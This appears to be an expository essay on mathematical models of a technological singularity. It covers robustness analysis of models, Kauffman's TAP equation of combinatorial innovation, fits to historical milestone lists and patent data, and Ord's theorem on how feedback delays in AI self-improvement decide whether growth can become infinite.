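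Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, describes a similar use of models in population biology. When biologists want to show that a common-sense expectation is "not necessarily so", they usually start with a simple model that leaves out factors they know to be at work. Realism matters less here because one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something must happen.

Proving an outcome impossible requires an argument that covers every run. Suppose the budget is fixed and no bonus can raise the speed of research above V projects per step. After t steps, civilisation has completed at most V × t projects, so there can be no singularity, whatever the random draws and however long a step lasts. Running the program could never prove this. Kokotajlo never saw late stagnation in his runs, but it could still be possible, even in his own program.

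A modeller can also compare the speed of two versions of a program that use the same time steps, such as one that turns vertical after 200 steps and another that does so after 500. Luck can reverse the order in a single pair of runs, so a fair test would give both versions the same random projects and bonuses and repeat the comparison many times. Some predicted orderings can be checked against history, as Kremer did with regions that had long been separated. Kokotajlo's program treats civilisation as a single unit, so it cannot compare a world where one company races ahead to one where many companies progress, a limit he accepted when a commenter pointed it out.

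Finally, a modeller can rank the assumptions by how much they matter. In the simple model above, the budget affects only the speed of growth, while the distribution of the draws affects whether there is a singularity. To find out whether real research could explode, it would therefore help to measure how often a breakthrough makes all later work much faster before estimating the exact budget. Such rankings depend on how far the modeller varies each assumption, and they cover only what is in the program. Commenters noticed that Kokotajlo's program had no laws or bureaucracy, and one suspected that it ruled out a single discovery that makes every other project trivial.

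### When agreement between models is evidence

The proposal to compare 1,000 models resembles a method that biologists have used for decades. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) argued that no model can maximize generality, realism and precision at once, and he preferred to give up precision. His models often specified only whether one quantity rises or falls with another, and predicted inequalities, such as a difference between tropical and temperate species, instead of exact numbers.

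A prediction may come from a model's simplifications rather than its essentials. Levins therefore studied the same problem with several models that shared a biological assumption but made different simplifications, a method he summed up as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". If the models gave the same result, he called it a robust theorem.

Levins also gave an example of a result that fails this test. In the logistic equation, a population that grows faster can have a smaller average size if its ceiling moves up and down, because it also crashes faster when it is above the ceiling. But if the ceiling is steady and predators remove a fixed share of the population each year, faster growth leads to a larger population. With a ceiling of 100 and losses of 10% a year, a population with a growth rate of 20% settles at 50, and one with a growth rate of 50% settles at 80. Levins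 concluded that biologists could not assert the original result as a fact about nature.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticized the method in 1993. *Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg 2005) explains that they considered three situations, in which modellers know that at least one of their models is true, know that all of them are false, or don't know either way. Agreement guarantees a true result only if at least one model is true, but people use this method because all their models are simplified and so, strictly speaking, false. With technological growth, all 1,000 programmers might leave out the same bottleneck and so agree on a wrong result.

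Weisberg accepts the argument for arbitrary collections of models, but thinks that it misses what good modellers do. His example is the standard model of predators and prey. Let r be the growth rate of the prey, m the death rate of the predators and b the number of new predators that result from each captured prey. The ratio of predators to prey, on average, is then

predators / prey = rb/m

A pesticide that harms both species lowers r and raises m, so the ratio of predators to prey falls. If b is 0.1 and the pesticide reduces r from 0.6 to 0.5 while raising m from 0.3 to 0.4, the ratio drops from one predator for every five prey to one for every eight. Both r and m are rates, so the unit of time cancels out of the ratio.

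In the basic model, the two populations also rise and fall for ever. If the modeller adds a limit on the number of prey, these cycles disappear, but the pesticide still shifts the balance towards the prey. The same holds if the modeller also limits how many prey each predator can catch. The modeller then looks for what the models share that produces the shift, and concludes that, other things being equal, a general pesticide will favour the prey if the growth of the prey mostly controls the number of predators and the deaths of predators mostly control the number of prey.

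Weisberg thinks agreement between the models helps to find this statement but does not confirm it. He trusts the statement because this kind of mathematics has described populations well in the past. A biologist who applies it to a particular lake or forest still has to show that the conditions hold there and that nothing else overrides them.

The equivalent for technology might be that growth accelerates if completed projects make later ones sufficiently easier. A large and varied set of simulations could help determine how much easier is enough, but could not establish that real research meets the condition.

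In *Robust!*, Houkes and Vaesen go further and argue that agreement within a family of models cannot make the family more credible than it was at the start, because the modeller chose the family before looking for agreement. For example, researchers have borrowed the predator–prey equations to describe how innovations spread. However well the different versions agree, their agreement is worth only as much as the prior reasons to think that such equations suit technology at all. Houkes and Vaesen also distinguish between changing a model's numbers, its causal structure and its type of mathematics. Kokotajlo mostly changed the numbers, though his four rules for research effort were a modest start on changing the causal structure.

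Many models can agree and all be wrong without any remarkable coincidence, as Harris (2021) explains in *The epistemic value of independent lies*. If several bathroom scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, the obvious explanation is that the person on them weighs 300 pounds, because the weight causes each reading. A future singularity does not cause anything in a programmer's model. The models may agree because the programmers share conventions, and showing that they agree because they describe the world correctly requires a separate argument.

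A more modest defence draws on *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, in which Lehtinen argues that when modellers remove an assumption they thought was necessary and still get the same result, they have reason to stop believing the result depends on it and to put more weight on the assumptions that remain. Kokotajlo did this when he fixed the research budget and still saw growth take off. If the vertical lines are genuine, his result does not depend on growing effort, and the bonuses and newly opened projects become the more likely cause. Lehtinen is clear that this is not, by itself, empirical support. It would become relevant to a forecast if someone had evidence about the remaining assumptions, such as data on how much one completed research project shortens the next.

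## Can a model of combining inventions be dated?

In Kokotajlo's program, a random draw decided how much each discovery helped with later ones. The theory of the adjacent possible gives a reason why discoveries should help at all. The biologist Stuart Kauffman, who proposed it, holds that new things come from combining existing things, as the aeroplane came from the glider and the internal combustion engine. The adjacent possible is everything that one such combination could produce. It grows with each invention, because inventors can combine the new thing with everything that existed before.

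### The TAP equation

Kauffman and his co-authors turned this idea into the TAP equation, which takes its name from the theory's initials:

M(t+1) = (1 − μ)M + α₁C(M,1) + α₂C(M,2) + … + α_M C(M,M)

On the right-hand side, M is short for M(t). The terms have the following meanings:

- M(t) is the number of different things at step t. Kauffman (2022), in *Is There a Fourth Law for Non-Ergodic Systems*, allows a thing to be a molecule, a species, a tool or an idea.
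- μ is the share of things that disappear in one step, as harness shops did after the arrival of the car.
- C(M,i) is the number of different groups of i things. Four things make four groups of one, six pairs, four triples and one group of four.
- αᵢ is the fraction of groups of i things that produce something new in one step. It usually falls as i rises, because larger combinations are harder to make work. A group of one stands for an improvement to a single thing.

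The simplest version has no losses and gives every αᵢ the same value, A. Four things make 15 groups in all, and M things make 2^M − 1, so the equation becomes

M(t+1) = M(t) + A(2^M(t) − 1)

If there are 4 things at the start and A is 0.01, the first step adds 0.15 of a thing, which makes sense only as an average.

| Step | Number of things |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 8.0 |
| 11 | 10.6 |
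| 12 | 26.2 |
| 13 | about 790,000 |
| 14 | a number with about 238,000 digits |

The number of things doubles over the first ten steps, then grows by a factor of about 100,000 over the next three. If the same rule runs continuously, as dM/dt = A(2^M − 1), the number becomes infinite after 9.3 steps, when it is still below 7 in the step-by-step version. Like Kokotajlo's program, the step-by-step version never becomes infinite.

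Kauffman and his colleagues offer the equation as an explanation of why technology changed so little for so long and then grew rapidly. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, describe growth from perhaps a dozen kinds of stone tool 2.6 million years ago to several hundred by the end of the last ice age, thousands in Mesopotamia and billions of products today. The equation produces such a curve without any special event to trigger the rapid growth. But Kauffman also applies it to 4 billion years of biological evolution and 13.8 billion years of chemistry, and it can roughly describe all three only because it does not specify how long a step lasts.

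### How many steps until the explosion?

Steel and colleagues study a version in which chance decides when new things appear and old ones vanish. They prove that the number of things is certain either to explode or to fall to zero, and that the expected wait is finite. If nothing vanishes and αᵢ = Pαⁱ, the expected time to the explosion is

(1/P) × the sum of 1/((1 + α)ⁿ − 1) over every n from the starting number upwards

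P is outside the sum, just as k was outside the integral in the general formula for t*. With 10 things at the start, α = 0.01 and P = 1, the explosion comes after 242 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 12.

Whatever the value of P, chance typically shifts the time of the explosion by only about 5% of the expected wait, and the rise from 10 things to 100 takes about four fifths of that wait. When Steel and colleagues let 1% of things vanish per step, seven of their ten simulated runs exploded and three died out.

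Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *The TAP equation*, count the steps to the explosion in a version that allows only combinations of two or more things and gives every combination the same chance of success, α. Starting from 2 things, the explosion takes 5 steps if α is 1, 85 if it is 0.01 and 7,800 if it is 0.0001. They describe α as "essentially degenerate with the units of the timestepping", meaning that lowering α has nearly the same effect as dividing the same history into more, shorter steps, at least until the explosion is close.

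Unless losses prevent the explosion, they delay it only by a limited amount. Starting with 2 things and a chance of 0.01, everything dies out if more than 0.5% of things vanish per step. At 0.49%, the explosion still comes, after 327 steps instead of the 85 it takes without losses.

Cortês and colleagues also let improvements to single things happen much more often than combinations. In their example, improvements add 1% per step, while each possible combination has a one-in-a-million chance. The number of things grows exponentially for about 210 steps and then explodes. The explosion comes with essentially no warning, like the abrupt turns in Kokotajlo's runs. Cortês and colleagues conclude that nobody could predict its timing until it had begun.

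This is true for someone who sees only the curve, but a forecaster who also knew the number of things and their chances of combining could calculate the date quite well. The explosion begins when combinations overtake single improvements, which in this example happens at about 17 things. If combinations were a hundred times less likely, it would begin at about 25 things, only about 35 steps later. The difficulty is deciding what counts as one thing. An economy with billions of products would have exploded immediately under these rules, so the model's things cannot be products as people ordinarily count them.

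### Fitting the model to economic history

In *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) tie the model's steps to calendar years by fitting it to world output from AD 1 to 2015. Output depends on capital, population and the number of types of goods, M. The fitted curve is almost flat for centuries and then rises sharply. They conclude that the Industrial Revolution needs no special cause, such as England's political institutions or Calvinism, because people had combined things in the same way for hundreds of thousands of years, and even a very low chance of success makes a takeoff certain eventually.

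The claim that a takeoff eventually happens needs no time unit, but the date depends on P, the multiplier for the chance of success. Koppl and colleagues accept that rulers who seized other people's inventions lowered P, but they say this would not change the basic story. A lower P wouldn't change whether a takeoff happens, but halving it would double the wait.

The fit is fairly weak evidence. The model has nine parameters, and Koppl and colleagues used historical population figures, which rose steeply over the same period, as an input. Steel and colleagues concede that a conventional model would produce a similar curve if mass production, transport and computing had raised the rate of innovation over a century or two.

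The parameter values printed in the paper also give the wrong timing if a step is one year. With 50 goods at the start and P at about 0.0006, the equation explodes after about 60 steps, or around AD 60. To put the explosion near the present, a step would have to last over 30 years, or P would have to be about 30 times smaller.

Koppl and colleagues do not forecast a technological singularity, and they say that explaining the past is easier. In *Explaining Technology* (2023), Koppl and a larger group also test the model on US patents from 1835 to 2010. They say the explosion of about 250 years ago was inevitable once the process had begun.

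Andrecut (2023), in *Reaction Diffusion TAP*, objects that the equation assumes unlimited resources. He adds a ceiling on the number of things and a stock of resources that innovation uses up. If resources grow at 0.2 per unit of time, the model still produces a long flat stretch and a sudden rise. At 0.1 it goes through repeated booms and busts, and at 0.075 innovation collapses. He holds the other rates fixed, so the outcome depends on how quickly resources recover relative to how quickly innovation uses them. Comparing the two speeds requires measuring both, but not matching the model's unit of time to calendar years.

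### Where the time unit goes

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, separate the time unit from the rest of the equation. In the original, αᵢ is a chance per step, so its value depends on how long a step lasts. They replace it with ν̄αᵢ, where αᵢ has no unit and the rate factor ν̄ carries the unit "per year". If αᵢ = αⁱ and nothing vanishes, the continuous equation is approximately

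dM/dt = ν̄e^(βM), with β = ln(1 + α)

Here ν̄ does the same job as k. Bellina and colleagues then look at the pace of events, ρ = dM/dt, instead of their number. Each new event raises the pace, and the pace grows at a rate of βρ, so

dρ/dt = βρ²

The rate factor no longer appears in this equation, but a date still requires a time scale because ρ is measured in events per year. The equation is the power law with r = 2, so the time remaining until the singularity is 1/(βρ). If β is 0.513 and events come 45 years apart, the singularity is 88 years away.

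The equation does give a prediction that doesn't depend on the unit of time. The wait for the next event is always β times the time remaining, so with β at about a half, each wait takes up about half of the time left.

### The dates from two lists of milestones

To measure ρ, Bellina and colleagues use two lists of major events. The first, which the forecaster Theodore Modis and the futurist Ray Kurzweil compiled, has 27 milestones, from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. The second, by the physicist Alexander Panov, has 20, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc. Bellina and colleagues give these formulas for the number of events per year, where t is the calendar year:

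- Modis and Kurzweil's list: ρ = 2.054/(2029 − t)
- Panov's list: ρ = 1.886/(2027 − t)

These dates match earlier fits by the social scientist Andrey Korotayev. His slides, *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History* (2017), contain the first formula and report that it accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the data. Bellina and colleagues get different dates when they fit the lists themselves.

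| List | Korotayev | Bellina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Modis and Kurzweil | 2029 | 2058 ± 18 |
| Panov | 2027 | 2016 ± 3 |

Korotayev's 2017 slides also give 2004 for what he calls the Panov–Diakonov singularity. Two of these dates have already passed. Bellina and colleagues attribute the differences to the fitting method and the choice of endpoint. Their formula starts from the last interval in each list, so the length of that interval has a large effect on the predicted date. In the first list, it is 45 years. If it were ten years longer and β stayed the same, the predicted date would be almost 20 years later.

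A smaller problem affects their date of 2058. They count ages back from 2020, but the first list puts the discovery of DNA's structure and the invention of the transistor 50 years ago. These date from 1953 and 1947, so the list's ages seem to be measured from about 2000. Correcting for this moves the predicted singularity to about 2038.

Bellina and colleagues' estimate of the rate factor, ν̄, is even less stable. From the first milestone in the Modis and Kurzweil list, they calculate a ν̄ of about 10⁻¹⁰ per year. The same formula applied to the 26th milestone gives a value about 360 times higher. If ν̄ were constant, both milestones should give roughly the same value. They warn that the continuous equation for M can go wrong where the gaps between events are long, and they reconstruct the number of milestones with a step-by-step rule instead.

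With that rule, they forecast the next two milestones for 2045 and 2065. Because 2065 is later than their singular date, they argue that the step-by-step model has no singularity. But as they use it, the rule makes each wait about two thirds as long as the last. Waits of 45, 30, 20, 13 years and so on add up to about 133 years, so infinitely many milestones would still arrive by around 2103. A rule that advances by a fixed length of time, as the TAP equation does, avoids this.

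Bellina and colleagues call the 2065 forecast "purely speculative" and warn against using the fitted parameters for long-term prediction. They think the date of a singularity is almost impossible to estimate reliably.

Korotayev (2022) doesn't expect an explosion in 2027 either, and sees more reason to treat the date as an inflection point after which global evolution slows down. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* also describes a hyperbolic trend that should not be expected to continue, because the similar trend in population ended in the 1960s. These formulas are no evidence for a slowdown, though one may well be coming. Bellina and colleagues point out that their models contain no limits on resources, so the models cannot predict when such limits will take effect.

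### Do the lists favour recent events?

People who compile lists of events know more about the last few centuries than about the Jurassic, and probably consider those centuries more important. Panov's list includes both the collapse of the communist bloc and the Cambrian explosion, when most of the major animal groups appeared. If compilers choose more events the closer they get to their own time, the apparent acceleration may result from how they select events.

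The milestones in the Modis and Kurzweil list are spaced as we would expect if this objection is right. Four are at least a billion years old, and each tenfold range of ages after that, down to 100 years, contains two to four. Any list spread evenly in this way produces a hyperbola that reaches infinity when the list was compiled, so a list compiled the same way in 1500 would have put the singularity in about 1500.

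The close fit doesn't resolve the objection. The wait after a milestone can never be longer than the milestone's age, so a list that runs from billions of years ago to the last decade will show a strong relation between the two.

The main defence is that different lists agree. Modis compiled his list from those of other people and institutions. In *The Twenty-First-Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, Korotayev analyses a second series of events and finds a similar pattern. *The Singularity in Big History* describes Panov's analysis as earlier and independent. Korotayev also notes that Panov mentions major technological breakthroughs when describing seven of his eight "biospheric revolutions", which suggests that the list reflects technological change.

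Agreement among the compilers makes it less likely that one person's taste produced the pattern. But they all looked back from about the same date, so they could share a bias towards the recent past, much as programmers could share the conventions Harris warned about. The breakthroughs have the same problem, because historians also choose them in hindsight.

*The Singularity in Big History* also points out that the milestone pattern resembles the hyperbola that researchers fitted to world population in 1960. Population figures avoid the objection about choosing milestones, because counting people requires no such choice. Bellina and colleagues, however, consider it a mistake to treat the two patterns as the same process. In the population equation, the number of people follows a hyperbola, whereas the hyperbola for milestones describes their pace, and their total number rises only logarithmically.

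A better test would be to fix a rule for what counts as a milestone and then apply it to later years. At the start of 2026, the formula with the 2029 date predicts one milestone about every year and a half. Without a fixed rule, a supporter could find enough milestones in recent news to match that rate, and a critic could reject them all.

### Patents grow without a singularity

Patents are a better record in this respect, because patent offices log them as they arrive. Bellina and colleagues use US data from 1800 to 2020. Each patent carries codes for the technologies it uses, so they treat a patent as a combination of codes. If P is now the number of patents and C the number of different codes, their model is approximately

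dP/dC = e^(βC)

The equation relates the number of patents to the number of codes and has no time variable. The fitted β is 0.0000418, so the number of patents doubles with about every 16,600 new codes. At the 2020 total of 160,586 codes, one more code goes with about 821 more patents.

The number of codes rose roughly linearly until about 1980, so the model gives exponential growth in patents over calendar time, which matches the long-run data and never reaches infinity. Patents still come from combining codes, but new patents do not add to the stock of codes, so there is no feedback to make the growth hyperbolic. Earlier combinatorial models of patents included that feedback and needed the assumption that old inventions lose influence with age to slow the growth to an exponential.

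To predict when the number of patents will next double, a forecaster would still need to know how many new codes appear each year. That rate depends partly on inventors and partly on how finely the patent office divides technologies into classes.

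## Is there still a singularity if every round takes time?

In an equation such as dA/dt = kA², each improvement immediately starts to speed up the next. Real feedback takes longer, because an AI system can't help design its successor until its developers have trained it, and a faster chip can't be used until a factory has made it. Ord shows that these delays largely determine whether growth can reach infinity. He begins with equations that have no delays, because even in these, growth can accelerate forever without a singularity.

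### Acceleration without a singularity

His main example is dA/dt = A ln A, where ln is the natural logarithm and A starts above 1. The growth rate of A is ln A, which rises as A rises. The growth rate of A is also the speed at which ln A increases. So ln A increases at a speed equal to its own value, which makes it an ordinary exponential and makes A the exponential of an exponential. A eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential, but it has a finite value at every date.

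The formula for t* gives the same answer, because the integral of 1/(A ln A) is ln(ln A), which has no upper limit. It grows slowly, though, and is only about 5.4 when A is 1 followed by 100 zeros.

The roboticist Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked for the border between this kind of growth and a singularity. If A grows at a rate of A(1 + ln A), it follows a double exponential with no singularity, but squaring the factor 1 + ln A produces one.

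In the table, A starts at 1 and initially rises at a speed of 1 per unit of time under every equation.

| dA/dt | A at t = 0.5 | A at t = 0.9 | A at t = 0.99 | A at t = 1 | A at t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 | 2.72 | 7.39 |
| A(1 + ln A) | 1.91 | 4.30 | 5.43 | 5.57 | 595 |
| A(1 + ln A)² | 2.72 | 8,103 | about 10⁴³ | infinite | no value |
| A² | 2 | 10 | 100 | infinite | no value |
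| e^(A−1) | 1.69 | 3.30 | 5.61 | infinite | no value |

At t = 0.9, the solution to dA/dt = A(1 + ln A), which has no singularity, is well ahead of the solution to dA/dt = e^(A−1). By t = 0.99, the two are nearly level. The second solution becomes infinite at t = 1, when the first is at 5.57.

Ord suggests one way technology could follow an equation like A ln A. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of A because researchers learn a little from each other. Multiplying the number of researchers by the contribution of each gives A ln A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, whom Sandberg quotes, similarly argued that doubling the number of internet users doubles the number of people served, but the value to each user grows only with the logarithm of the number of users. Although Kurzweil is associated with the word "singularity", he thought a mathematical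 one unlikely because he doubted that a finite world could hold infinite knowledge.

Ord considers the range of such equations narrow, and growth can easily fall outside it if researchers duplicate each other's work or ideas get harder to find. He gives these equations more than a brief mention because delays make growth of this kind far more likely.

### Ord's theorem

A loudspeaker amplifies the sound from a microphone, the sound travels back to the microphone, and the loudspeaker amplifies it again. If they are 30 metres apart, each trip takes about a tenth of a second, so the volume rises in steps. These steps are so short that a smooth curve describes them well enough, but when AI systems help to build their successors, a step can last months or years.

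Ord calls the length of one trip around a feedback loop the generation time, a term that he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Let Tₙ be the length of round n and Aₙ the level after it. Each round adds a gain that depends on the present level:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

Suppose each round adds f(A) = A² to A, starting from A = 1. The levels after successive rounds are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and more than 3 million. Under the continuous equation dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity after one unit of time. If each round lasts one unit, A has only reached 2 by then, and it never becomes infinite, because at any date only a finite number of rounds have happened and each added a finite amount. This is true however steeply f rises.

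A singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds before some date, which is possible only if the rounds get shorter. Ord's theorem gives the exact conditions. There is a singularity if, and only if,

- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total, and
- the gains from the rounds add up to infinity.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, A stays below a limit even after infinitely many rounds. But if the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, A passes any given level after finitely many rounds. Those rounds take less time than the total of all the generation times, so A passes every level before that total has elapsed.

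A singularity requires both conditions, however easily one of them is met. In one of Ord's examples, the rounds last 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A. A grows extremely fast with each round, but the lengths of the rounds add up to infinity, so there is no singularity. In another, round n lasts 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to A. All the rounds fit into about 100.6 units of time and the gains add up to infinity, so there is a singularity.

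The second example also shows why the theorem shouldn't be taken too literally. The loop would have to run more than 10⁴³ times for the gains to total 100. If the first round took a year, the last would take about 10⁻³⁶ seconds, and no physical research process could be that fast.

Someone might object that real progress does not come in separate rounds, because developers make many overlapping improvements. Ord gets the same result for smooth growth with a delay. Suppose the speed of progress depends on the level that A had reached T months earlier:

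dA/dt = f(A(t − T))

For the next T months, the speed depends only on levels that A has already reached. Those levels are all finite, so A is still finite at the end of that period. The same argument applies to each following period of T months, so A never becomes infinite. As with rounds, a singularity is possible only if the delay shrinks quickly enough.

### Solomonoff's shrinking rounds

Ord illustrates a loop that does get shorter with a simplified version of the model in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). As in Yudkowsky's 1996 argument, AI researchers run on the computers they improve, so successive doublings of speed take two years, one year, six months and so on.

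To find the total, call it S:

S = 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …

Halving every term gives

S/2 = 1 + ½ + ¼ + …

which is the original series without its first term. So S/2 = S − 2, and S is 4. The doublings all fit into four years, and after each one the time left equals the length of the round just finished.

If each round instead takes a fraction q of the previous round's time, the total is T₁/(1 − q), where T₁ is the length of the first round. When rounds get only 10% shorter each time, q is 0.9, and a first round of two years gives a total of 20 years. An uncalibrated model can supply q, which has no unit, but someone has to measure T₁ to get a date.

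Solomonoff himself used continuous equations, with c for the size of the computer science community, including machines, and x for computing power per dollar. Both start at 1:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

Spending, R, buys machines that enlarge the community, and a larger community improves the machines faster. He set a to 0.173 per year, so that a community of constant size would double computing power per dollar every four years. Combining the two equations gives

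dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the c² term dominates, so the growth exponent is 2. The delays of five to twenty-one years in the background section come from this equation.

Solomonoff also estimated dates. In 1985 he guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars, so 10,000 such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would cost 100 billion. If the price halved every four years, it would fall to about 100 million by 2025, when his growth calculation begins. With spending of ten million dollars a year, the model reaches infinity about eleven years later, in 2036. He thought the community would very probably grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years, though he did not take the infinity literally.

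Even the hundredfold increase depends on very short rounds. In Solomonoff's equations, the cost of computing halves every 4/c years, which is about five months when the community has grown tenfold and about two weeks when it has grown a hundredfold. He recognized that the continuing fall in costs was the critical assumption. Earlier falls had required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and his equations set no minimum time for inventing and manufacturing the next one.

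### How much faster must each generation be?

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, asked how strongly knowledge must speed up computers for a singularity to occur. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed, as when a better algorithm halves the work and a better circuit doubles the number of components on a chip. This gives V = e^W, where V is speed and W is knowledge. If humans add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially. If computers add knowledge in proportion to their speed, there is a singularity.

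He soon decided that V = e^W was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. But the singularity remained even with V = W², which would hold if, for example, each computer's power and the number of computers both rose in proportion to knowledge. It disappeared with V = W.

Ord connects this threshold to generation times. If the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first, the rounds shrink as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, which is too slow for the total time to be finite. If it is n² times as fast, they shrink as 1, ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which adds up to about 1.64. If the first round took two years, infinitely many rounds would then fit into about 3.3 years.

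In an online exchange, *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hal Finney doubted that the growth of knowledge could stay proportional to total computing power. He expected diminishing returns and losses from coordinating ever more computers and people. Moravec's weaker equations address part of this objection by allowing knowledge to have a diminishing effect on speed, but they still assume that computers produce knowledge in proportion to their power.

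### What happens if the rounds stop shrinking?

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to the most advanced chip-making process might take decades, and improving how developers train an AI model might take months. Redesigning the software around a fixed model can take seconds, but these fast loops cover only a tiny part of what makes AI better, and Ord expects their gains to run out quickly if nothing else improves. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* gives a similar ranking, with the shortest delays for training new models and the longest for building new chip factories.

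Suppose Solomonoff's series runs as before, but no round can take less than a month. The first five rounds last 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1½ months. The next would have taken three weeks without the minimum, but it takes a month, and so does every later round. The table also shows a minimum of six months.

| Months elapsed | No minimum | Minimum of one month | Minimum of six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
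| 36 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 42 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 45 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| 46½ | 32 | 32 | 8 |
| 48 | infinite | 64 | 16 |
| 60 | no value | 262,144 | 64 |

If rounds take at least a month, speed has grown 64-fold by 48 months, when the original series becomes infinite. It now doubles every month, which is exponential growth. For most purposes, 48 months is still a useful date, because that is about when doublings go from taking years to taking a month. If rounds take at least six months, growth has already settled into two doublings a year by then, so a forecaster who had calculated t* would have picked a date when nothing special happens.

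In this series, each doubling halves the time the next one takes. So if rounds can become at most 24 times shorter, the acceleration ends after computers have become roughly 24 times faster, whatever the unit of time.

If progress reaches a minimum generation time, the shape of later growth depends on the gain per round. A fixed gain produces a straight line, and a fixed percentage produces an exponential. If the percentage itself keeps rising, growth is faster than exponential but still has no singularity. Ord finds a fixed percentage quite plausible, and describes an intelligence explosion in four phases:

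1. AI improves exponentially at the pace of human research.
2. AI takes over more of the research and the rounds shorten, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The rounds cannot get any shorter, and AI improves exponentially at the pace of machine research.
4. AI approaches a ceiling and growth levels off.

A hyperbola could fit the second phase well and fail in the third, long before intelligence reached any ceiling.

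### Why doubling time is not enough

Forecasters usually report doubling times, which are much easier to find than generation times. Ord shows how the two are related:

doubling time = generation time / number of doublings per round

If one loop doubles A in each one-month round and another quadruples it in each two-month round, both have a doubling time of one month. The doubling time can therefore shrink because rounds get shorter or because each round multiplies A by more, but only shorter rounds can lead to a singularity.

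For example, suppose every round takes a month and squares A, which starts at 2. After successive months A is 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. A doubles once in the first month, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth, so the average doubling time halves every month. The doubling time approaches zero, but A is still finite after a year, with 1,234 digits.

Another practical advantage of generation time is that it can be measured in days, without a scale of intelligence. Whether AI is accelerating can depend on which scale is used. Ord points out that computers' chess ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. But the ratings are logarithms of playing strength, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the two main stages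 of training: learning from large amounts of data, and practising tasks whose answers a computer can check.

### Can measurements confirm or exclude a singularity?

The theorem gives a simple reason for Ord's conclusion that a finite stretch of measurements can neither establish nor rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the equation. If we have measured a hundred rounds, their total time is finite, however long each one took. Whether all the rounds together take a finite time therefore depends only on the later rounds, which nobody has observed.

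In the table of shrinking rounds, the first two columns agree until 46½ months. By then, an observer would have seen five doublings, each in half the time of the last, and might confidently forecast a singularity six weeks later. That forecast is wrong if rounds cannot take less than a month. An observer who has only seen rounds that last a year could just as easily make the opposite error, because rounds might begin to shrink once machines take over a step that only people could do before.

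Recent arguments about AI rely on measurements of this kind. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, METR found that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of this acceleration. The acceleration could be the start of a series of ever shorter rounds, or a single change of pace followed by exponential growth at twice the old rate.

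On the other side, the futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates from current data that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, though he says he could be wrong and asks for better data. By Ord's argument, this estimate cannot rule out a later singularity. But Naam mainly claims that a sudden explosion is not coming soon. Current data are much better evidence for this claim, because it requires only that the loop's strength not change greatly in the near future.

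Ord recommends measuring how the growth exponent changes over time, and how quickly and how far generation times can fall. The minimum generation time is partly an engineering question, so researchers can study it before anyone gets close to that minimum. Li and colleagues take up two related questions that can't be answered from the power-law equation alone, namely how early an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth, and how a delay in deploying new systems would affect the singularity.

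### Are continuous models good enough?

People who use the power law can reply that their argument does not depend on growth becoming infinite. Sandberg argued generally that a model with a singularity can be a good fit before it breaks down. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that software improvements alone could plausibly make AI progress faster and faster, even with a fixed stock of hardware. Ord notes that Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that shorten their own training, and that they do not suggest the improvements could go on indefinitely.

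In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) state their forecast in years of AI progress, without mentioning infinity. They give a probability of about 60% that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten.

An invented example shows how much the delays matter to claims of this size. A starts at 1 and initially grows by 10% a month, with an exponent of 2. The second column of the table uses the continuous equation. The third applies the same rule in monthly rounds, Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + 0.1Aₙ², and the last also assumes that no round can more than double A.

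| Months elapsed | Continuous growth | Monthly rounds | Monthly rounds, doubling at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 10 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 10 | infinite | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 11 | no value | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 13 | no value | 58 | 39 |
| 16 | no value | 26 million | 315 |
| 28 | no value | finite, but vast | 1.3 million |

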